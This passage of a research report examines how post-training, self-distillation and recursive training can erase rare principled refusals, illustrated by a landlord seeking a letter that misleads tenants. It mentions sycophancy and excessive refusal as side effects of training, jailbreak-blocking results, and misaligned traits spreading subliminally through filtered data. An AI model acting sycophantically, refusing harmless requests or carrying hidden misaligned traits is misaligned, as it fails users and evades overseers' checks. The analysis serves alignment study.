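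Across three models, their method reduced sycophancy from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also blocked about 99% of jailbreaks written by an attacker trained against each model. BCT blocked fewer, but the paper gives its average as 87% in one place and about 95% in another, so the size of the gap is unclear. BCT also reduced one 20-billion-parameter model to single-digit accuracy on three tests of general ability, which makes it more plausible that BCT damaged Africa and Mani's models too.

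In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact and trained the student to respond as if it had the fact too. One prompt was a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The trained model declined and explained the choking hazard. This is close to a principled refusal, since the reason applies to the specific request. The property company could try the same approach by telling the teacher that tenants have a right to contest an eviction and that the letter would deceive them. If the teacher then refused reliably, the student might learn to refuse without the reminder. The training may also cause excessive refusals, as one of the three models became less willing to answer harmless questions on similar topics.

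*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to show a trait equally often under different prompts, while leaving it free to vary how it phrases its responses. The developer can match every prompt's rate to that of a chosen reference prompt or to the average across prompts. If a model refused to write the letter 85% of the time under one prompt and 15% under another, averaging would bring both rates to 50%. Using the first prompt as the reference would make refusal more reliable, but using the second would remove most of the refusals.

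In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to reduce misbehaviour that appears only under certain prompts. According to *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, BCT also worked against attacks that give a model a harmful persona, but methods that act on a model's internal activity either failed or suppressed harmless behaviour as well.

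All of these methods require someone to decide which parts of a prompt the model should ignore. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that consistency training makes models follow cues less, without teaching them which cues they should take into account. BCT reduced cue following by about 20 percentage points for the cue used in training, but had no measurable effect for cues that were not in the training data.

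Consistency training can remove principled refusals because they often depend on a single detail in the prompt. Suppose the clean prompt asks for a letter telling tenants that they cannot contest an eviction, and the wrapped prompt adds, "They can, but they never check." A model that did not know the law might reasonably write the first letter but refuse to write the second because it would deliberately deceive the tenants. Training the model to treat the addition as irrelevant would teach it to write both.

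## Does ordinary post-training narrow behaviour too, and is what disappears erased or hidden?

Ordinary post-training can narrow a model's behaviour even without any vote, though much of what disappears seems to be hidden rather than erased. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. The assistant often gives a few typical responses where the original model gave many different ones, which researchers call mode collapse. Some of the missing responses return when a user asks for variety or a particular point of view, and others return only after more training. This is less reassuring when the missing response is a refusal, because a user who wants a misleading letter is unlikely to ask the model to consider refusing.

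### How preference training favours the common answer

The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Training also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point.

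Without the penalty, a language model can end up giving only the response that a bare majority of raters prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two responses, one of which 51% of raters prefer. An accurate reward model scores that response slightly higher, and a language model that maximises the score will give that response every time.

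The penalty protects the less popular response, but it also passes on the starting model's own leanings. For a choice between two responses, Xiao and colleagues' result amounts to

odds after training = odds before training × (odds among raters)^(1/λ),

where the odds are the probability of one response divided by that of the other, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula assumes a perfect reward model and training that reaches its optimum.

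Suppose 60% of raters prefer the property company's misleading letter to a refusal (odds of 1.5), and the starting model writes the letter 85% of the time (odds of 5.67). With λ = 1, the odds after training are 5.67 × 1.5 = 8.5, so the model refuses 10.5% of the time even though 40% of raters preferred a refusal. With λ = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and the refusal rate falls to 0.3%.

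The starting model's habits can also outweigh the preference of most raters. If 60% of raters preferred the refusal, a model trained with λ = 1 would still refuse only 21% of the time, because a strong penalty preserves those habits. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.1 would raise this to 91%, which exaggerates the raters' majority. With λ = 1, the trained model matches the raters' split only if the starting model was evenly divided.

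Starting models can strongly favour some responses over others. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is a cause, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. This makes the measurement a poor guide to how a model tends to behave. A model that usually writes letters can still give a short refusal a far higher probability than any single long letter, because the probability of writing a letter is divided among many different letters.

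A controlled experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) fits both halves of the formula. The experiment used RLHF to train Llama-3.1 towards one side of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. When the penalty was strong, the model generally kept to the side it already favoured, whichever side the training rewarded. But these models put little probability on either of the offered answers, so their choices are less certain. With the weakest penalty, the model chose the rewarded side on 92% of new questions.

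The result was almost the same, at 93%, when a random quarter of the training labels favoured the other side. The minority view had already largely disappeared before the language model's training began. The reward models preferred the majority's side on at least 92% of their training questions, so they did not reproduce most of the contrary labels. When the labels split 55 to 45, the language model chose the majority's side on 70% of questions. Training the reward model can therefore make a minority view rarer, and training the language model to maximise the reward can make it rarer still.

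Raters' tastes may add to the narrowing. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of mode collapse to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the narrowing then begins in the preference data and is not caused by the training algorithm alone. Even a slight bias can matter. If raters thought the letter and the refusal equally good but chose the letter 55% of the time because it read more naturally, refusals would fall from 15% to 2.3% under the formula with λ = 0.1.

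Where raters do want a refusal, the same bias might lead them to prefer a stock phrase to an explanation of the tenants' rights. The refusal rate would then hold steady or rise while principled refusals became rarer. This is an inference from the general argument, since the evidence for typicality bias does not cover refusals.

### When a model teaches itself

Some post-training narrows behaviour even when the responses are correct according to an answer key. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a form of self-distillation similar to CANON. In both methods, a copy of the model that has seen a solution teaches the student. Their method uses an attempt that matches the answer key as the solution, while CANON uses one chosen by majority vote.

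In theory, reinforcement learning with an answer key and a penalty for moving away from the starting model rewards all correct solutions equally. If one correct method is four times as common as another before training, it is still four times as common at the optimum. Self-distillation can widen that gap because the more common method is more likely to appear in the example the teacher is shown, and the teacher then gives more probability to responses that resemble the example.

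Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice among 100 actions, in which two separate groups earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning kept both groups in use at every penalty above zero that they tried. Self-distillation settled on whichever group the starting model slightly favoured, however large the penalty.

They also trained two language models on science questions to compare self-distillation with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that TTRL uses. Here, GRPO scored answers against an answer key.

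| Model and training | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better on a single attempt but gained much less from further attempts. A developer who measured only average accuracy would prefer it and miss the loss of variety.

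That loss hurt performance in another test, where a smaller Qwen model had to find paths through a graph. The training graphs had both short and long routes to the goal. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues removed a link from the routes to one of the two targets, the self-distilled models solved almost none of the new graphs, apparently because they had learned only the easy routes. Showing the teacher varied examples from other models didn't help.

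These findings don't contradict CANON's gains across repeated attempts at competition problems, because those gains were measured against the untrained model. Self-distillation could improve on an untrained model and still leave less variety than reinforcement learning would.

The results on the science questions also cast doubt on token entropy, a common measure of variety that is higher when a model's word choices are less predictable. The self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, yet they solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts at each. Entropy can therefore stay high while a model loses whole strategies.

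### How alike are the answers of finished models?

Comparing one model before and after post-training gives direct evidence of narrowing. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked Llama 2 and its chat version 434 questions on disputed topics, five times each. They measured how much vocabulary the answers to the same question shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose from 0.17 in the original model to 0.36 in the chat version, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on 50 requests for advice and suggestions. The chat version's answers were also much longer, which could account for some of the overlap.

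Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model and prompt combinations. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The study can't show how much of this similarity comes from post-training, because it compares models with each other and not with their earlier versions.

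Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the responses answer the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the shared prompt. It is hard to say how much of that convergence is excessive, because nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

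Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but 36 other comparisons appeared, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example overstates the usual narrowing.

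Most of the rare comparisons, however, came from responses that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never appeared in a response that settled on one. A model can list five metaphors, but it can't both write the misleading letter and refuse to write it. It could add a warning about the tenants' rights, but the company could delete the warning and send the letter. So variety within a response is a poor substitute for variety between responses when the choice is whether to act.

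The same limit applies to a more reassuring result from Lake and colleagues, who found that the chat version of Llama 2 lost little useful information even though its answers had become more alike. The content that appeared only in the original model's answers was usually of low quality. Much of the variety lost between answers now appeared within individual answers. For example, on disputed questions the original model tended to answer yes or no, while the chat version more often presented both sides.

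### Asking for what is missing

Asking a model for variety brings back some of what it rarely produces by default. With the Verbalized Sampling method, a user asks for several responses at once, each with a probability. For example, the user might request five jokes about coffee and then draw one at random according to the stated probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of responses.

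The probabilities that Verbalized Sampling asks for may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for many answers, using questions that have several correct answers. With up to 50 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request covered 88.6% of the correct answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 89.8%. For GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% and Verbalized Sampling 84.3%. The first answer alone covered only 6.1% in all four cases, so asking for more answers made a large difference with either method.

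A similar prompt could reveal a hidden refusal. The property company might ask its model for five different responses to the letter request, and one of them might be to decline. That would show that the model can still refuse. But if the model gave declining a probability of 15%, that would not show that it refuses 15% of the time in ordinary use. These methods have been useful mainly for jokes, stories and lists, and their effect on refusals is unknown.

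Lake and colleagues also gave the original Llama 2 a few examples and hints about content, and it produced answers much like the chat version's. This suggests that post-training mostly brings out behaviour that the original model already had. It doesn't show that a prompt can make the chat version behave like the original, which recovering a lost disposition would require.

### A changed default and a lost ability

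A model's default is what it does when the prompt doesn't specify an approach. Dierking and colleagues distinguish this from steerability, the ability to adopt a given point of view when instructed. Training can change the default while leaving the ability intact. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones when asked.

To test whether training also damages the ability, Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two answers each matched one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1 towards each side of six values. They then tested the models on questions held back from training, first with a neutral prompt and then with instructions to answer from each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow both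 instructions. They also asked the models to identify which answer matched a description of each side.

Finally, they gave the trained models further training on the identification task alone. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 at each stage.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After identification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
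| Follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies the answer for each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training almost eliminated steerability on the multiple-choice questions. In most cases where the model didn't follow an instruction, it also failed to identify which answer matched the instruction, so it appeared unable rather than unwilling to follow it.

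The loss looks much smaller when models answer in their own words. An automated judge scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully adopts the requested side. When the instruction favoured the side that training had opposed, the trained models averaged 5.12, compared with 6.28 for the original model across both sides. The trained models could still argue for a view they almost never chose in a multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice tests alone could therefore make a disposition look erased when an instruction can still bring it out.

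Identification training restored steerability but not the old default. It took few training steps, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was still in the models. It probably also taught them something new, because they ended up more steerable than before any training. This was clearer in a repeat with political survey questions, where steerability fell from 46% to 31% after one-sided training, then rose to 66% after identification training. The identification and steering prompts were also similarly worded, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

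A model can lose a default behaviour while keeping the ability to produce it, and how much ability it loses depends on how hard the developer trains it. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They varied the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. The default shifted almost completely at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest.

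These experiments pushed models towards one side of a single value, while commercial post-training combines many goals. They also ran each configuration only once, and none of the questions concerned refusals. The results are better evidence for the distinction between what a model does by default and what it can do than for any particular estimate of loss in a deployed model.

For most behaviours, a changed default does users little harm as long as the model keeps the ability, because someone who wants a vegan recipe or an unusual metaphor can ask for one. But a refusal to write the misleading letter mainly benefits the tenants, who aren't part of the conversation and can't ask the model to refuse. If refusals fall from 15% to zero when the company makes its ordinary request, the tenants have lost that protection, even if the model would still refuse when told to consider their rights.

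The company could add a standing instruction not to mislead tenants, and a model that had kept the ability would probably follow it. But the company would have to anticipate the problem, and may not want to prevent it. A principled refusal is most useful in cases nobody thought to write a rule about, where it can only come from the model's default behaviour. The retained ability still helps with repair, since a model that can recognise a misleading letter probably needs less retraining than one that can't.

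High steerability has a drawback here too. Dierking and colleagues count it as a loss when a model no longer follows instructions to switch sides. That makes sense for cultural preferences, but a model that switched just as easily on the letter would stop refusing when told to put the company's interests first. To refuse reliably, the model must take the tenants' side into account without being prompted, and continue to do so when instructed otherwise.

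### Traits that pass through filtered data

A trait can also reach a new model through data that shows no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on them. That copy chose the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour could also spread this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

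The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the signal in the numbers was specific to the base model, rather than a hidden message about owls that any model could learn from. Fine-tuning or instructing a model slightly changes the probabilities of all its outputs, including unrelated ones. A student that starts from the same parameters and imitates those outputs tends to move in the same direction as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single, sufficiently small training step.

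A disposition might therefore survive in a successor built on the same base model, even after a filter removes it from the visible outputs. Suppose the property company deletes all 300 refusals from its records and trains the successor on the 1,700 letters. If one model had produced both the refusals and the letters, training on the letters might still pass on a slight tendency to refuse. But the letters are also direct examples of compliance, which would probably have a much stronger effect.

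The letters in the company's actual records carry no such trace, because the three agents that always refuse never wrote any. The 17 agents that always comply wrote all 1,700, so any subliminal effect would favour compliance. The refusing agents could pass on their disposition only through other work, such as rent reminders and repair notices, if the company kept those records. Even then, only three of the twenty agents would have that disposition to pass on.

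Subliminal learning is also too unreliable to count on as a safeguard. Africa and Mani, whose consistency training experiments appear in the previous section, could not induce it reliably. Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave their teachers strong traits, and a refusal that appears in 15% of samples is much weaker. It is also uncertain whether any trace would last through several generations of models. The company could test whether the refusal passes to the next generation by training one copy of the base model on rent reminders from the refusing agents and another on reminders from the complying agents, then asking both for the misleading letter.

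## What happens to rare behaviours when each generation learns from the last?

When each model learns only from the previous model's outputs, a rare behaviour can disappear by chance, even if nothing in the training favours one behaviour over another. This drift is faster when the training data contain fewer examples of the behaviour. Adding new data to the old data, instead of replacing it, largely stops drift. If a vote or another filter selects the new data, however, keeping the old data only slows the loss. The experiments use encyclopaedia articles, stories, novels, images and simulated data. None measured refusals, so applying their results to refusals is an inference.

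### The discovery of model collapse

The term "model collapse" spread in 2023 through a preprint by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. A later version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024), distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary very little.

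Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, then had it write a 64-token continuation for each 64-token block of text. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size, and repeated the process for each generation. One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage about churches, but by generation nine the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

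The average results were less dramatic. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose at first and then levelled off. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) puts the plateau in the 2023 version at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

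Later models increasingly produced text that the first model would have been likely to write, a sign that they had lost rare content. They also made new errors, producing some text that the first model would almost never have written.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to finite samples, because a rare item may not appear in the sample that trains the next model. Limits on what a network can represent and imperfect training also contribute. In their language experiment, beam search may also have contributed. The models used it to generate text, and it looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favours typical text, much as a vote does, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples.

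### The Wright–Fisher model of drift

The Wright–Fisher model, which Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed for population genetics in the early twentieth century, describes how the frequency of a gene variant changes by chance alone, when the variant has no advantage or disadvantage. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this process to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that a simple program that learns only word frequencies from its own output follows the model exactly.

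Suppose the property company's model refuses to write the misleading letter with probability p. The company samples M responses, and trains a successor that copies the frequencies in the sample exactly. If K of the responses are refusals, the successor refuses with probability K/M. Across many repetitions, this has

- an average of p,
- a variance of p(1 − p)/M, and
- a probability of (1 − p)^M of being zero.

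If the refusal rate is 15%, a sample of 20 records contains three refusals on average, but has a 0.85^20, or about 4%, chance of containing none. If the rate is 1%, a sample of 100 records has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of containing no refusals.

In this model, the loss is permanent. A successor trained on a sample without refusals never refuses, so the next model has no refusals to learn from. Likewise, a successor trained only on refusals always refuses, and so do all later models. Every line of successors eventually ends in one of these two states. Because the average refusal rate across lines stays at 15%, 15% of lines must end up always refusing and 85% never refusing. Shumailov and colleagues prove the same result for any number of possible behaviours, and *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) extends it to much more general kinds of data.

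A standard measure of diversity, H, shows how quickly this happens. H is the probability that two responses drawn at random show different behaviours. With two behaviours it equals 2p(1 − p), or 25.5% when p is 15%. Two responses from the successor each copy one of the M records. With probability 1/M they copy the same record and can't differ. Otherwise they copy separate records, which differ with probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/M, and after t generations it is

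H₀(1 − 1/M)^t,

where H₀ is the starting diversity. The variance of the refusal rate grows at the same time, reaching p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/M)^t]. The table applies these formulas to a refusal rate of 15%, with the typical deviation (the standard deviation) in percentage points.

| | 20 records per generation | 2,000 records per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate, any generation | 15% | 15% |
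| Typical deviation after one generation | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| Typical deviation after ten generations | 23 points | 2.5 points |
| Chance of no refusals in the first sample | 3.9% | Practically zero |
| Generations until diversity halves | 14 | About 1,400 |

### Why a large dataset may not protect a rare behaviour

Drift depends on how many examples of a behaviour there are, so a large dataset can still lose its rarest content quickly. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive an approximate formula for the chance that a behaviour has disappeared by generation τ:

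e^(−2Mp/τ).

If a behaviour has frequency p, the first sample of M records is expected to contain Mp examples of it. A behaviour with a frequency of 1% has about 20 examples among 2,000 records and a 37% chance of having disappeared after about 40 generations. With 100 records, it has about one example and a 37% chance of disappearing after one generation.

In one simulation by Benati and colleagues, each generation drew a million samples from 100 possible outcomes. Even with such a large sample, an outcome first disappeared after 46 generations on average, because the rarest outcomes had few examples. The researchers also retrained a small neural network on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples each time. The network first lost one of its 30 possible states after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of results over 100 repetitions closely matched their theory.

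Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues use similar mathematics to argue that drift is a negligible threat to large models. In the simple model, the time until every output is identical grows in proportion to the amount of data. They estimate that, with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing the start of such a collapse.

That estimate is for total collapse, but a particular behaviour can disappear much sooner. Suppose a huge training set contains only 20 requests to mislead tenants, three of which were refused. The relevant sample size for this behaviour is closer to 20 than to the size of the whole dataset. Training on similar cases, such as requests to mislead customers or employees, might help preserve the refusals, but the simple model leaves out this generalisation.

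### Drift compared with voting

A majority vote pushes a behaviour's frequency in one direction, while drift can move it either way. In the earlier example, two rounds of voting cut the refusal rate from 15% to 0.02%. Copying 2,000 records without a vote would usually leave the rate between about 12% and 18% even after ten generations.

Drift and selection also respond differently to more data. Doubling the number of records halves the variance that drift adds in each generation, but under selection, holding twice as many votes only makes the fall in refusals more predictable. A developer who sees refusals decline steadily in several separate lines of models has reason to suspect selection, since drift would probably raise the rate in some lines.

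Drift removes rare mistakes as readily as rare behaviours worth keeping. Riis added unusual spellings to Jane Austen's text and repeatedly retrained a simple language model on its own output. The standard spellings became more common, but some of Austen's rarer words disappeared. Drift would likewise remove an excessive refusal about as fast as a principled one if both were equally rare.

### Networks that copy inexactly

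Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly, and Gilestro found that their errors can slow or speed up the loss of rare items. He trained several kinds of small network on their own outputs and compared the results with pure drift. Two networks that generated sequences tended to smooth the distribution, giving some probability to items that weren't in their training data. They lost rare items more slowly than under pure drift, but they also kept producing spurious items.

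An image network did the opposite and concentrated on the most common items. Gilestro trained it on 30 kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then trained each new copy on images drawn by the previous one. Within 15 generations, the network was drawing only one kind. He reproduced both patterns by adding one adjustment to the Wright–Fisher model, either a small mutation rate or a change in sampling temperature.

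Language models also generate sequences, so the smoothing result may be the more relevant one. It suggests that a lost refusal could come back, since a network can give some probability to responses it never saw in training. Successors also often start from a pretrained model that may refuse for reasons unrelated to the company's records. The permanent loss in the pure drift model may therefore not occur in practice. However, Gilestro's sequence networks were far smaller than modern language models, and he warns that a smoothing network can keep every item while getting the proportions badly wrong. If a refusal rate fell from 15% to 0.1%, the behaviour would still exist, but it would protect very few tenants.

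Even slight sharpening can outweigh drift over several generations. Suppose each generation samples between refusing and complying at a temperature of 0.9, which raises the odds of refusal to the power 1/0.9. The refusal rate falls from 15% to 12.7% in one generation and to 0.7% after ten. With 2,000 records, drift alone would typically move it by only 2.5 points over ten generations. The example is simplified, because language models apply temperature to each token and not to the decision as a whole. Still, a developer who copies outputs without a vote can't assume the process is neutral.

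### Rare phrases disappear before rare words

Drift can also change how a model expresses a behaviour before removing the behaviour. Riis trained simple language models on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. These models choose each word according to the two words before it. If that pair did not appear in the training text, they use only the last word, or overall word frequencies. In each generation, he replaced some or all of the text with the model's output and trained a new model on the result. The table shows how much of the original vocabulary and how many of the original three-word sequences survived 12 generations.

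| Author | Words surviving, a quarter of text replaced each time | Words surviving, all text replaced | Three-word sequences surviving, all text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 86.0% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Austen | 84.7% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Darwin | 82.5% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

A three-word sequence is easier to lose than a single word because all three words have to survive and appear together in the right order. As sequences disappear, the model falls back on shorter contexts more often, and its prose becomes more generic. Riis describes this experiment as an illustration of his theorems and doesn't claim that modern language models behave the same way.

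If something similar happens to refusals, principled ones could turn into stock ones while the overall refusal rate stays the same. Suppose each of the 300 refusals in the company's records connects the letter to a particular right of the tenants. Any one explanation may appear only once or twice, while a phrase such as "I can't help with that" appears in many of the refusals. Repeated copying would probably preserve the common phrase but lose many of the explanations. Larger models might resist this, because they can learn the general idea that the letter deceives tenants and express it in new words.

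### What gets published affects what survives

People and software rarely publish everything a model writes, and later models learn from what they do publish. Riis uses simulated writers that plan a few words ahead to compare two kinds of rule for choosing what to publish. Under a descriptive rule, the writers publish text that reflects what is already typical, while under a normative rule they favour text that meets a standard such as quality, correctness or novelty.

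Riis proves that descriptive publication eventually makes the text record "shallow". In a shallow record, knowing more than the last few words doesn't help predict the next one, so planning ahead no longer makes any difference. Normative publication can preserve deeper structure, which Riis measures by how far the text differs from what a model with a short memory would write. In a simulation with an alphabet of five symbols, this difference fell almost to zero under the descriptive rule but settled at a positive level under the normative one. The paper gives two values for that level, 2.57 bits and 0.109, so its size is uncertain.

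The second half of the theorem partly follows from its assumptions. It covers only standards that require structure a short-memory model can't produce, so we should expect that structure to persist. It also depends on gradual rules, which favour better text without rejecting everything else. A strict majority vote rejects every losing answer, so the theorem doesn't show that the structure would survive training on votes.

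A normative rule also protects only what it rewards. If the property company kept only the clearest and most persuasive letters, it would preserve good writing but remove refusals as thoroughly as a vote would. To preserve principled refusals, the standard would have to reward honesty towards tenants. Riis makes the related point that if people publish only successful proofs or working programs, later models can imitate the results more easily but have less chance to learn from failed attempts. Refusals could be lost in a similar way if the company treats them as failed attempts at a letter.

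A standard based on agreement does not protect against error. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 60 agents scored only on how well they agreed settled confidently on a wrong answer. He acknowledges that this follows directly from the scoring rule.

### What happens when developers keep the old data

Most early studies of model collapse replaced the whole dataset in every generation, which developers have little reason to do. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a common proposal to keep some of the human-written data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping all the data from earlier generations. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original set. These stories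 either replaced the previous data or were added to it, and the researchers then trained a new model from scratch on the result.

When new stories replaced the old ones, the models' average error on test stories rose with each generation. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Part of the advantage could have come from having more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old stories with enough new ones to match the accumulated dataset's size. Error still rose, though more slowly. The original stories therefore mattered, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

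Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple linear models. When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so it adds less error. The added errors shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so their sum never exceeds about 1.65 times the first. When new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit.

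Keeping the old records also limits drift. Suppose the company starts with three refusals among 20 records and adds 20 unfiltered responses in every generation without deleting any. If each successor copies the frequencies in the accumulated records, the typical deviation in the refusal rate never exceeds 6.4 percentage points, however many generations follow. If each generation's responses replace the previous records instead, the deviation reaches 23 points after ten generations. Accumulation also keeps the three original refusals in the data, so the behaviour can't disappear completely.

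Borkar's proof suggests that even a little data from outside the loop can prevent total collapse. If some of each generation's data come from a fixed outside source, the long-run average matches that source, although individual generations fluctuate around it. A refusal that makes up 15% of the outside data would appear 15% of the time on average, but could be much rarer in a particular model. How much outside data would keep the refusal common enough in every generation is a separate question.

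### When accumulation isn't enough

Accumulating data from earlier generations does not always prevent degradation. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on its own images, starting each generation from the same original model. Image quality declined in every setting they tried, including one that kept all the earlier images. Even with 90% real images in each round, a standard measure of error doubled within six rounds.

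The guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt, was the setting that mattered most. High values led to exaggerated colours and repeated patterns, and low values led to blur. Yoon and colleagues explain this as selection that cuts off part of the distribution in each round and so shifts the average. This may be why accumulation worked less well than in the language experiments, since errors in a consistent direction do not cancel out as batches accumulate, as random errors tend to.

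A vote on refusals would also produce errors in a consistent direction. Suppose the company keeps its original 2,000 records, 300 of which are refusals, and adds 2,000 new ones in each generation, each chosen by a vote of five responses. If each successor copies the frequencies in the accumulated records, refusals fall from 15% of the data to 1.9% after nine new batches. The decline is much slower than when each batch replaces the last, but it continues because the new batches contain almost no refusals.

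### Does stable average quality protect a rare behaviour?

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including a sharp rise in average error, any rise at all, an error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare content. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not because the error had stopped rising.

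Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also show that one kind of collapse can occur without causing another. Shumailov and colleagues had proved that if a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the average error grows without limit and the curve eventually narrows to a point. But the error grows because the curve's centre moves randomly, not because rare values are lost. Average error is therefore unreliable evidence of whether rare content has been lost or preserved.

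Average error can hide the disappearance of a rare behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears in one test passage in 10,000, and a model becomes about 150 times less likely to produce those passages. The model's loss, a standard measure of prediction error, rises by about 5 on those passages but by only 0.0005 on average, a change that a developer would probably never notice.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment suggests that rare features can disappear even when the original data is kept. They trained a series of models on photographs of faces, adding generated images to the training data while keeping the originals. Error rose much more slowly than when generated images replaced the earlier data, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. This is weak evidence because it comes from looking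 at sample images, not from a count. For their language experiments, they reported average error and a few sample stories, which can't show whether rare kinds of story survived.

Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on both papers, think fears that future models will be useless are exaggerated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how quickly. As far as they know, researchers have linked accumulation only to average error, not to the other kinds of collapse. A principled refusal that appears in a handful of records could disappear from later models even if their average performance stays the same or improves.

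## What changes when many models train on one another's outputs?

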